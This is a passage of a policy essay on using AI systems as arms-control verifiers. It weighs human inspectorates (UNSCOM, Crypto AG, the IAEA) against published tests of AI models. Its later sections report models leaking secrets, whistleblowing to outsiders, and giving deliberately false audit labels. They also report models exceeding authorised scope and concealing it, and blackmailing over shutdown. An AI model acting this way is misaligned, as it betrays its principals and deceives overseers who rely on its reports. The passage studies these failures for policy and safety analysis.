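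A's own AI adviser can catch bad reasoning and claims that conflict with what A already knows. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues describe, GPT-5.1 called its offer "more balanced" although the offer raised GPT-5.1's share of the gains from 27% to 93%. The model on the other side objected, and they reached a fairer deal. In another, Google's Gemini rejected GPT-5.1's claim that no trade could benefit both sides, and secured the best trade possible. These are selected examples, and AI advisers also make mistakes. In bargaining where it did not know its opponent's limit, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a deal worse than no deal in 6% to 9% of negotiations.

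Knowing less than the other side might not always handicap an AI. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which examines honesty and credulity in bargaining models, found that the uninformed side benefited from its ignorance, although in theory the side that knows more should take most of the gain. GPT-5.1's behaviour when it knew the other side's limit suggests that states should not count on this benefit.

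An adviser without access to B's files cannot tell A whether B would really refuse anything above 61. It can tell A that accepting 61 makes sense only if A is at least 90% confident that B would, and it can ask what the verifier has done to justify that confidence.

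## What inspectors and neutral carriers have done with secrets

No AI verifier has a track record that a state could examine before trusting it, but human inspectors have one, as does at least one supposedly neutral company that handled governments' secrets. The best-documented abuse took place inside the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998.

### How UNSCOM came to depend on spies

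After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept an embargo on Iraqi oil until it did. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, took the lead on nuclear weapons, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with the rest. UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, expected a quick technical job. He said in a Yale-UN Oral History interview, *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), that he had assumed Iraq would hurry to comply because the embargo was costing it about $30 million a day. Instead, his first chemical weapons team found burnt documents outside a laboratory, and Iraqi guards shot at inspectors who were chasing a convoy of trucks that had left a suspected nuclear site.

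UNSCOM now had to find things that Iraq was hiding, so it needed intelligence from governments. The United States supplied a U-2 reconnaissance plane, which flew over Iraq once or twice a week. German and later Chilean crews flew UNSCOM's helicopters, and foreign intelligence services passed on tips. Governments also lent UNSCOM much of its staff, Ekéus said in *Shifting Priorities* (Scoblic and Rice, 2000).

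Ekéus tried to stop secrets from flowing back to those governments. In 1991, American team leaders reported their findings straight to Washington until he stopped them. Every expert signed a contract to report only to him. Before showing a government an inspection report, he removed sensitive details such as the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq. Only he and two others knew where the inspectors would go next, partly because he feared that somebody was warning Iraq.

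### Two eavesdropping operations

UNSCOM knew about one American eavesdropping operation in Iraq but apparently not about another.

Ekéus approved the first eavesdropping operation in 1996. The Iraqi forces that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both. Anyone listening for orders to hide weapons would also learn how Saddam protected himself, and Ekéus warned members of the Security Council about this in early 1997. Inspectors carried commercial scanners and sent their recordings to Israel, Britain and the United States for decoding. In March 1998 the United States took over and installed automatic equipment that sent the intercepts by satellite to its National Security Agency (NSA).

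US officials told the Washington Post in January 1999 that Washington gave UNSCOM everything relevant to its work and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam's government. They said that what they kept had proved of little use for that purpose. Klevnas reproduced the article in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*.

After the takeover, UNSCOM depended on the NSA for transcripts. Israel had provided full transcripts, but the NSA sent only partial ones, which only UNSCOM's chairman and his deputy could see. UNSCOM had no way to tell what was missing. At one point its officials were so suspicious that the Americans let them visit the NSA to inspect the raw material. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine and one of UNSCOM's chief inspectors, told Vest and Madsen (1999), in *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*, that Britain withdrew its staff because the Americans would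 not explain how they would use the data. Ritter then recruited an Australian specialist, who complained of collecting a huge volume of material without ever hearing whether any of it was useful.

The second operation was a more serious abuse, but the evidence for it is weaker. UNSCOM had video cameras at weapons sites across Iraq, and in March 1996 it began sending their pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman (1999), who relied on documents and unnamed officials, the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and hid antennas inside them to pick up ordinary Iraqi military communications, such as orders to infantry and armoured units. Most of these communications had nothing to do with banned weapons, and one inspector remarked that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

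An American official told Gellman that the United States had not wanted its access to depend on a multinational body that might change how it worked. Officials had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but they thought the stakes were high and discovery unlikely. A dishonest operator would weigh the same things. In this case, though, much of the damage from exposure would fall on UNSCOM, so the United States had less reason to hold back than UNSCOM's own managers would have had.

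Iran and Britain picked up signs of the American eavesdropping before UNSCOM's leaders learned of it. An Iranian agent in Baghdad detected encrypted transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans might be eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters there. British intelligence intercepted his message and in May 1997 asked the NSA for an explanation, but did not get one.

The US State Department would neither confirm nor deny Gellman's account. Ekéus did not believe it, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have found any extra antennas. His successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, reportedly said in private that if it was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers".

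### The report of 15 December 1998

Iraq blocked UNSCOM's monitoring in October 1998, then promised full cooperation on 14 November, just in time to avoid an American and British attack. If UNSCOM and the IAEA confirmed that Iraq was cooperating, the Security Council would begin a comprehensive review of its disarmament. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, sent both inspectorates' findings to the Council a month later (Annan, 1998, *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General*).

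Butler wrote that Iraq had cooperated with most monitoring inspections but had obstructed the search for hidden weapons. He had asked for twelve sets of documents and received one, which did not seem to contain what he wanted. His inspectors could not get acceptable access to a Ba'ath Party headquarters, and Iraq had cleared two other sites of anything relevant before they arrived. He concluded that Iraq had not provided the full cooperation it had promised. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iraq had given his inspectors enough cooperation to work efficiently. Annan suggested three ways forward, including giving Iraq more time.

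Both reports could have been honest. The IAEA had only a few nuclear questions left to settle, while UNSCOM was still looking for records of chemical and biological weapons. The two bodies also had different standards of proof. Ekéus recalled that UNSCOM had treated Iraq as guilty until proven innocent, whereas the IAEA was used to friendly cooperation with its member states and did the opposite. The Council, not Butler, had chosen "full cooperation" as the test, and it was a demanding one, since a state that opened a hundred sites but closed one would fail.

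The United States and Britain did not wait for either report. They ordered their forces on 13 December to attack on the 16th, according to Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq*. The Irish Times' *Butler denies his UN report on Iraq served US war aims* adds that the White House was telling congressional leaders about the attack nearly four hours before Butler finished writing. Security Council members were meeting about the two reports when they heard that the bombing had begun.

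Iraq and its supporters had no time to answer Butler's findings, as in the example of the verifier that publishes five days before a vote. But the hurry came from Washington, where US officials said they had wanted to catch Iraqi forces off guard and prevent Annan, Russia or France from stepping in with a diplomatic solution.

The American government ordered the attack before Butler reported, so his report cannot have persuaded it to attack. The report was useful as a public justification, and one US official called Butler "the trigger". Officials admitted that they had known his wording in advance and had tried to influence it "at the margins", though they denied making it harsher. A state can therefore benefit from influencing a verifier's verdict even if it learns nothing new from the verifier.

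The strikes lasted 70 hours and hit more than 100 targets, including presidential palaces, the security forces and the Republican Guard, but no suspected chemical or biological production plants. The intercepts would have been useful for finding some of these targets. Vest and Madsen wrote that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather information for future bombing. No official seems to have confirmed this, and American planners also had satellites and other sources.

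### Butler, Ritter and Ekéus

Butler said his report rested on the work of UNSCOM's experts and "danced to no one's tune". He later told Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, that the start of the bombing had surprised him and that using force was not his decision. He had withdrawn his inspectors from Baghdad the night before, so he clearly thought an attack was possible, but this does not show that he helped to plan one. His four visits to the US mission to the UN on the day before he finished the report are harder to explain away, but US officials would have expected a negative report without them because his disputes with Iraq were well known.

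Ritter made a much more serious charge against Butler, which appears in *Ex-UN Inspector in Iraq*. He said Butler had told him earlier in 1998 to provoke a confrontation, and had drawn a timeline on a blackboard under which the United States could finish bombing before the Muslim holy days. Butler called this "utterly and completely false". No other witness appears to have settled the matter.

Ritter also told Democracy Now!, in *Scott Ritter on the Untold Story* (2005), that Iraq was meeting every requirement when the bombing began. He had resigned four months earlier, and his claim is hard to reconcile with Butler's list of specific refusals. But he was right that Saddam did not expel the inspectors in December, since Butler withdrew them.

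Ekéus's account changed over time. In 1999 he thought the hidden antennas could not be real. A year later he said he did not know whether there had been an undercover operation, but that if there had, it was "stupid beyond belief". By July 2002, when talk of an American invasion was growing, he had no doubt the United States had tried to use the inspections for its own purposes. He said on Swedish radio that it had wanted to know where Saddam was, which would be useful if anyone wanted to kill him. He also said there had been attempts to provoke crises that could justify military action. At other times, he said, the United States had pressed inspectors to call off searches, and Russia had tried to manipulate UNSCOM too (BBC News, *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'*, 2002). The Irish Times' *America 'exploited' UN Iraq arms inspectors* noted that he did not make clear which of these things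 had happened during his tenure and which during Butler's.

The three men disagree about how far UNSCOM resisted the pressure, but they all describe a state, not UNSCOM itself, benefiting or trying to benefit from Iraq's secrets.

Iraq needed UNSCOM's certificate to end the embargo, which might have given UNSCOM leverage like that of Lizzeri's monopoly certifier. But the Security Council decided what effect the certificate would have, and the United States had a veto there. Responsible Statecraft (2023) recounts that Ekéus suspected the Clinton administration meant to keep the sanctions in place. If so, UNSCOM had little to offer Iraq, even if it had wanted to make a deal.

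The affair ended UNSCOM. Iraq refused to let UNSCOM's inspectors return, and a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments (Arms Control Association, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, which was to inherit its assets, including its files on Iraq's weapons. China, France and Russia abstained.

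### Crypto AG

American intelligence had to smuggle its equipment into UNSCOM, but it co-owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. The company sold to more than 120 countries, and Swiss neutrality was part of the machines' appeal. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. They arranged for many of the machines to use weakened encryption so that they could read customers' messages. The BND left in 1993 and the CIA in 2018.

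The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the ownership in February 2020, using internal histories from the two agencies. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the main facts later that year and found that the Swiss intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company. Rumours had circulated for decades, and Vest and Madsen mentioned one in 1999, along with Crypto AG's denial.

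According to the Post, the NSA read messages between President Anwar Sadat and his government in Cairo while the United States was mediating between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978. The mediator therefore knew things about Egypt's position that Egypt had not chosen to share. Nobody has shown publicly how this affected the agreement, and it would be hard to show because Egypt had many reasons to accept the terms.

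The owners also faced the captor's problem of using what they knew without revealing how they knew it. After a bomb killed American soldiers in a West Berlin discotheque in 1986, President Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin, which strongly suggested that somebody was reading Libya's codes. Iran later arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, and held him for nine months. Like most of his colleagues, he knew nothing about the scheme.

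The two agencies and their governments gained from this. The company also made money, but its secret owners took the profits. Crypto AG never judged treaty compliance, so it had no findings to slant. It more closely resembles an AI verifier with a backdoor, one that does its visible job well while copying everything to whoever built it.

### Iran and the IAEA

Iran says the IAEA has also served Iran's enemies. On 31 May 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium had grown sharply and that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear work at several sites in the past. On 12 June the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next morning, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there on 22 June.

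Iranian officials said that the IAEA had created the conditions for the attack and had leaked the names of nuclear scientists, several of whom Israel killed. The reports, the vote and the strikes are documented, but no independent evidence has publicly confirmed the leak. Israel had another possible source for the names, because its agents had stolen a large part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. This doesn't clear the IAEA, since a state that had infiltrated the agency would want such an alternative explanation. Grossi also accused Iran of obtaining confidential IAEA documents when he addressed the Board in June 2025.

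The IAEA probably did not steer anyone into the war. Grossi said soon after the first strikes that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that the agency had good access and that nobody really doubted its main conclusions, yet "bombs are still falling" (Brundage, *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*). He points out that the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb, which inspectors can determine less reliably than how much uranium it is enriching. Both governments had their own intelligence. They were likely to find things out for themselves, or thought they were, so the IAEA had little of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over them.

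Iran responded with a law, passed after the strikes, that suspended cooperation with the agency. From then on, Iran decided each inspection request in coordination with its Supreme National Security Council, a foreign ministry spokesman said in ABNA's *Grossi*. Inspectors returned to several undamaged sites in late 2025 (Qazinform, *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*), but not to the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed.

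A second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. More attacks on nuclear sites followed. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month, but by mid-November they had still not seen any other key facilities. The IAEA then said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

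On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was over for good and Iran's conditions had been met. He suspected that the IAEA really wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). He offered no proof, but the concern would be reasonable even if every inspector were honest. Inspectors would have to establish what the bombs destroyed to learn whether the uranium survived, and their report would go to a Board that includes the United States.

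An inspectorate's information advantage can disappear quickly when a state withdraws. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment site at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there the next day. Israel attacked before they could visit, and the agency still does not know exactly where the site is. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, but it cannot say how much there is now or where it is (Libnanews, *Iran*, 2026). According to the IAEA, 440.9 kilograms would be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further.

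Nobody has yet shown that any party gained from IAEA secrets, though Israel did if Iran's allegation is true. The agency has lost most of its access.

### The rules that bind the IAEA and the OPCW

The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn in their work. Under its standard inspection agreement, the agency may pass specific details about a country's facilities only to its Board and to staff who need them. The agreement also lets a state reject individual inspectors and require the agency to study especially sensitive design documents on the state's premises instead of taking copies away.

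The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has an annex on confidentiality. Information goes only to staff who need it for their work. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. During an inspection, a state can protect secrets unrelated to the convention, for example by covering equipment. If an employee breaks the rules, the director-general can impose penalties and lift that person's immunity from prosecution. A special commission settles disputes between states over breaches. But the annex says the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so the main consequence of a leak for the organisation is damage to its reputation.

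These rules have not stopped every leak. News agencies routinely quote confidential IAEA reports within hours, as they did with the one on Iran in November 2026. The reports go to many governments, any of which could be the source, and contain inspectors' conclusions rather than their raw files. The OPCW had a more serious breach after its inquiry into an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in 2018, when internal documents reached the public. Some suggested that the final report had left out inspectors' doubts. An investigation for the OPCW concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had broken confidentiality, and the organisation stood by the report. The leak did not expose a state's industrial or military secrets, but it helped Syria and Russia politically, because they denied that Syrian forces had carried out the attack.

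States have also tried to break into inspectors' networks. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers whom it had caught outside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for hacking into the organization's wireless network. The attempt suggests that Russia thought the OPCW's secrets or internal discussions were worth the risk.

But much of this work has been uneventful. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). There seems to be no confirmed case of either organisation blackmailing a state or trading one member's secrets for a favour from another.

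### How much states rely on institutions

In the Uppsala University data, two-party agreements rarely use inspectors from a treaty body or outside organisation, but nearly half of agreements with more parties do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this is because large numbers of states would struggle to coordinate mutual inspections, and because a state cannot dismiss a neutral body's findings as easily as a rival's.

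States rely on institutions most for the most hostile checks, challenge inspections, which follow an accusation of cheating. Institutions run 9 of the 13 challenge inspection mechanisms in the data, but only 21% of all mechanisms. Their inspectors also tend to have access to whole areas, while states that inspect each other usually look closely at particular items. An institution may therefore see more that is unrelated to the treaty.

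Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as permanently running cameras, at eight or nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. UNSCOM's video relays were one example. Cameras spare a state constant visits, but somebody has to build and repair them, and American operatives are said to have got their antennas into Iraq by doing that work. An AI verifier would run entirely on equipment built by others.

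These figures count what agreements provide for. They don't show whether inspectors kept secrets or whether states trusted the institutions they used. When a treaty has dozens of members, states may have no practical alternative to such an institution. Some agreements reduce the need for trust, as the nuclear test-ban treaty does by giving every member the monitoring data.

### The verifier or whoever controls it

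In the two cases with strong evidence of abuse, UNSCOM and Crypto AG, intelligence services took the secrets and their governments benefited. The human record therefore gives much more reason to fear that someone will capture an institution than that the institution itself will misuse secrets. The record also fits Farrell and Newman's theory, in which a state gains power from a hub within its reach. The United States could exploit UNSCOM just by supplying the technicians, the decoding or the equipment, without controlling the whole commission.

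This finding has a built-in bias, because undetected abuse leaves no record. Suppose you start by thinking there is an even chance that somebody has secretly misused an inspectorate, and that the public learns of one such abuse in five. If you then find no known abuse, the probability that there was one falls only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%.

If four in five abuses were discovered, it would fall to 17%. The lower discovery rate seems plausible, since Crypto AG's owners kept their secret for most of fifty years. Anyone surveying neutral suppliers in 1985 would probably have counted the company as a success.

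Some kinds of abuse are also easier to discover than others. Hidden antennas and ownership papers are physical evidence, and many people have to know about them. An official who softens a finding to protect his budget needs no accomplice and may write nothing down. Institutions may therefore have acted in their own interest more often than anyone can show, although the sums and careers at stake were small compared with what a state could gain from reading a rival's military communications.

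The record is least informative about an AI that acts for itself. No official at UNSCOM or the IAEA could read and remember every member's files and compare them all. Ekéus deliberately did not tell his own staff where they were going next. An inspector who wanted to exploit everything his organisation knew would first have had to collect it from colleagues, any of whom might have reported him. An AI verifier would not need to ask anyone if it had already read all the files.

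## What AI systems do with confidential information

Language models already read private e-mail, medical notes and company files for their users, and researchers have begun to test what the models do with this information. The tests use invented secrets, most of which belong to colleagues in one organisation rather than to rival states. But they still cover most of the ways an AI verifier could fail, from accidentally revealing a secret to making a threat.

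### When one person's secrets reach another

Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) wrote 265 scenarios for *PiSAs* in which several colleagues share an AI system. In one group, a hospital coordinator has to decide where a patient should go next. The decision depends on a few facts, such as whether the patient is stable, and should not depend on the other private facts in the files. The AI gathers the facts it considers relevant and then decides. The researchers told every model to put privacy first, ran each scenario three times, and counted a private fact as misused if the AI passed it on in any run.

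| Model | Private facts misused by one agent with all the files | Correct decisions | Private facts misused with one agent per person | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 19% | 76% | 12% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 25% | 74% | 9% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 40% | 83% | 11% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 43% | 66% | 17% | 52% |

In a study of eight AI models, a single agent with everyone's files misused 37% of the private facts on average. An AI verifier would most resemble this agent. When each person had a separate agent, the average fell to 19%, largely because the agents shared less information of every kind.

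The rate of misuse depended heavily on the type of secret. As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol misused 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, 36% of private details attached to a fact it needed, and 43% of facts that looked relevant but weren't. Suppose B's records say that a computing cluster stood idle in May because its engineers were hunting for a spy. A verifier checking B's computing needs has to know that the cluster was idle. The spy hunt is a private detail attached to that fact, and B's rivals would want to know about it.

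Even the 0.2% would add up for a system that reads a whole government's files. If each of 500 secrets independently had a 0.2% chance of appearing in a report, the chance of at least one appearing would be 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63%.

A verifier's report may also go to every party at once, which makes secrets harder to keep. Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *MuPPET*, built 562 workplace group chats in which an AI assistant knows something sensitive about the person it speaks for. In one comparison, a note told the model who should not learn the secret. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still revealed it in 14% of replies meant for one colleague and 27% of replies to a whole group. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% and 23%. The researchers also asked the models who was in the chat and what they could properly share. The strongest models often answered correctly even about chats in which they had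 revealed the secret.

Agents also leak more after seeing other agents disclose information, according to *Got a Secret?* (2026). *AgentCIScope* (2026) found that agents are much better at guarding a credit card number or another explicit identifier than at guarding contextual details like a person's preferences. A verifier with the same weakness might protect a password but reveal that a general doubts his own army.

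Strict privacy instructions reduce leakage but also make answers less useful. Without special instructions, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49% of Ruzzetti and colleagues' chats. The strictest privacy prompt cut this to 9%, but the share of useful answers fell from 82% to 66%. When the model had to reason through each disclosure step by step, it leaked in 13% of chats and 72% of its answers were useful. Filtering can also remove relevant information. In Gupta and colleagues' single-agent tests, the best filter reduced misuse to 6% but kept only 78% of the facts needed for the decision, compared with 97% for GPT-5.6 Sol without a filter. A verifier that lost a fifth of the relevant evidence could easily miss a violation.

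Memory helped the agents find what they needed, but it also gave them a new way to leak secrets. Without memory, between 15% and 28% of the facts meant to be hidden from a colleague reached that colleague's agent, depending on the privacy instructions. With both private and shared memory, between 36% and 50% did. The agents sent fewer messages, but they stored secrets where other people's agents could read them.

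### Telling outsiders without being asked

A model may also disclose a secret deliberately because it thinks disclosure is right. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as office assistants in a fictional AI company that is about to publish a safety claim about its new product. The model finds an old test suggesting that the claim is false. It raises this with management, which tells it to drop the matter.

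Models sent confidential material to outsiders in 9 of 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 3 of its 20 runs, six other models once each, and the remaining six never. Twenty runs without a disclosure are weak evidence that a model keeps secrets reliably, because a model that disclosed them in 14% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of disclosing none in 20.

The count also omits indirect disclosure. In one run, the company's systems blocked an e-mail from Claude Opus 4.5 to outside auditors. The model then gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee, played by another AI that had been instructed never to suggest going outside the company. Claude listed the ways a human could get the evidence out and helped her word a message to researchers at other companies, which she posted. A verifier that interviewed a party's staff, as Forethought imagines, could similarly disclose information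 through them, even if its own reports went only to the agreed recipients.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) staged various kinds of misconduct to test what makes agents more likely to disclose it. Disclosure rates varied widely between model families. They rose when the instructions told the agent to act morally, and fell when its task was more complex or when it had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. A verifier that follows an agreed plan would therefore probably disclose less than one told only to do the right thing.

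Suppose a verifier is counting B's chips and finds evidence that B's army has tortured prisoners. Its mandate covers only chips, and B opened its files on that condition, though many people would want the verifier to tell somebody about the torture. If states think a verifier might report anything shocking, they will hide files from it or refuse to sign the agreement. The verifier could also be wrong, and B would then face an accusation it could answer only by revealing more secrets. A might even plant forged evidence of B's crimes in A's own files for the verifier to find and report.

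The opposite failure is also possible. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, the founder of a failing company has quietly paid himself $35,000 and wants his AI assistant to help wind the company up. In 13 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 created or altered company records in ways that could hide the evidence. In another run, it leaked the facts to a lawyer, then warned investors from the founder's laptop after he told it to stop. OpenAI's published rules call for its models to refuse in such cases, and Anthropic's similarly favour raising concerns or declining to continue.

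### Verdicts that depend on their consequences

Kydd's mediator cares what happens next, so the parties don't believe it. An experiment by Lynch and colleagues shows the same problem in AI judges. They collected 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order to help with either mass surveillance or experiments meant to distress other AIs. Each judge had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct answer was always "non-compliant". But the prompt also told the judge that the developer would use records with that label to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

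Claude Mythos Preview gave the false answer, "compliant", 86% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 74% of the time. When the prompt instead said that the developer would train against behaviour labelled "compliant", false answers fell to 17% for Mythos Preview and 3% for Opus 4.8. The records and the question were the same, so the difference came from the stated consequences. In some cases the judge acknowledged the correct label in its written reasoning before giving the other one.

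Models from other developers gave fewer false answers, with 11% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Lynch and colleagues chose subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and they warn against ranking developers on this result. Other models might give false verdicts on other subjects. A treaty verifier could usually predict the consequences of its findings, because the treaty would specify them. If it expected a finding against B to start a war, it would have a much stronger reason to lie than these judges had.

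When the prompt used a stricter definition that counted any refusal as non-compliance, even one made for ethical reasons, Mythos Preview's false answers fell from 86% to 7%, but it gave no usable label 76% of the time. Allowing the judges to decline had a similar effect under the original definition. Most Claude judges' responses were then refusals to label, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a false answer 27% of the time and Mythos Preview 4%. A refusal is better than a false verdict because the parties know they have no finding, but a verifier that refused whenever the stakes were high would be of little use.

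In a longer test, an AI auditor questioned a model over many steps and then wrote a report ending with a label. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, and GPT-5.4 in none. In one run, Opus 4.6 accurately described the refusal in its report but then labelled the model "compliant". Anyone who read the report could have noticed the contradiction. Limiting a verifier to a yes or no answer protects secrets but prevents this kind of check.

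### Staying within the authorised scope

A verifier that looks beyond the files it is allowed to read gains an information advantage that the treaty did not grant. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. OpenAI designed the test after some of its agents escaped a security exercise and broke into another company's systems. In the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

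The UK's AI Security Institute ranked the same two models in the opposite order. In its simulated security exercises, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes noted that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, for example because it judged the action harmless. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and said that Astra might have behaved differently because it was aware of being in a simulation. States could not rely on either result alone and would need to test a verifier on tasks close to its real work.

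On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. The model tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within bounds.

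A verifier would need the same balance, because it will overlook cheating if it stops at the first missing file and read things no party agreed to show it if it never stops. Inaccurate self-reports would be a particular problem for Forethought's auditor, which is supposed to tell the parties how good its access was. Separate software could log every file the model opens, which would be better evidence than the model's own account. OpenAI says it monitors everything Astra and similar models do internally, including their written reasoning. A similar record of a verifier's work would be another store of the parties' secrets.

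Asking precise questions can also help. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro was running an AI experiment it had objected to. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. In one run it reported a routine success, and it admitted disabling the key part of the experiment only after a manager asked whether the approved settings had been used. Only one of the other eleven models hid an intervention, and it did so once. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so it might behave differently in real work.

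### Blackmail in staged offices

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests models for blackmail. It does not count a response as blackmail if the model tells a person's boss the secret without setting a condition for keeping quiet.

The best-known results date from 2025. Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 play an office assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and finds compromising e-mails about the engineer responsible. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic's Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* reported that the model used blackmail in 84% of runs. That June, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers. In the main test, a model managing a fictional company's e-mail discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in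 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

The setting was highly artificial, because the researchers placed the shutdown plan and the affair close together in a small set of e-mails and left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down. In a variant of the test, however, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real and 7% of the time when it wrote that it was being tested. This makes it harder to dismiss the threats as an act for the researchers.

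No Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has behaved this way in the test, according to The Next Web (2026). In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think the problem arose because Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and rarely showed a model acting on its own with tools. They think the model treated an unfamiliar dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

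They then compared ways of retraining Claude Sonnet 4. Training on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the model's average rate of misconduct in three such tests only from 22% to 15%. Adding the AI's reasons to the examples lowered it to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked just as well with far less data. In a separate experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Anthropic's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

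A score of zero can mislead if the training was too close to the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of the test improved the score without reducing misconduct in very different situations. Anthropic trained the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 this way. Lynch and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Anthropic trained its later models differently, so that figure may not apply to them. But *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimates how often its models recognise tests. It adds that the AI evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

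Anthropic had to stage this coincidence, but it would arise naturally for a verifier that read staff messages. If a state were thinking of leaving the treaty, the verifier would find the plans to shut it down in the same files as the planners' own secrets. Other results suggest that a person could use a model for blackmail even if the model had no motive to blackmail anyone. In one of Lynch and colleagues' runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro dug up a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. An obedient verifier might give the same help to its operator or to someone who had seized control of it.

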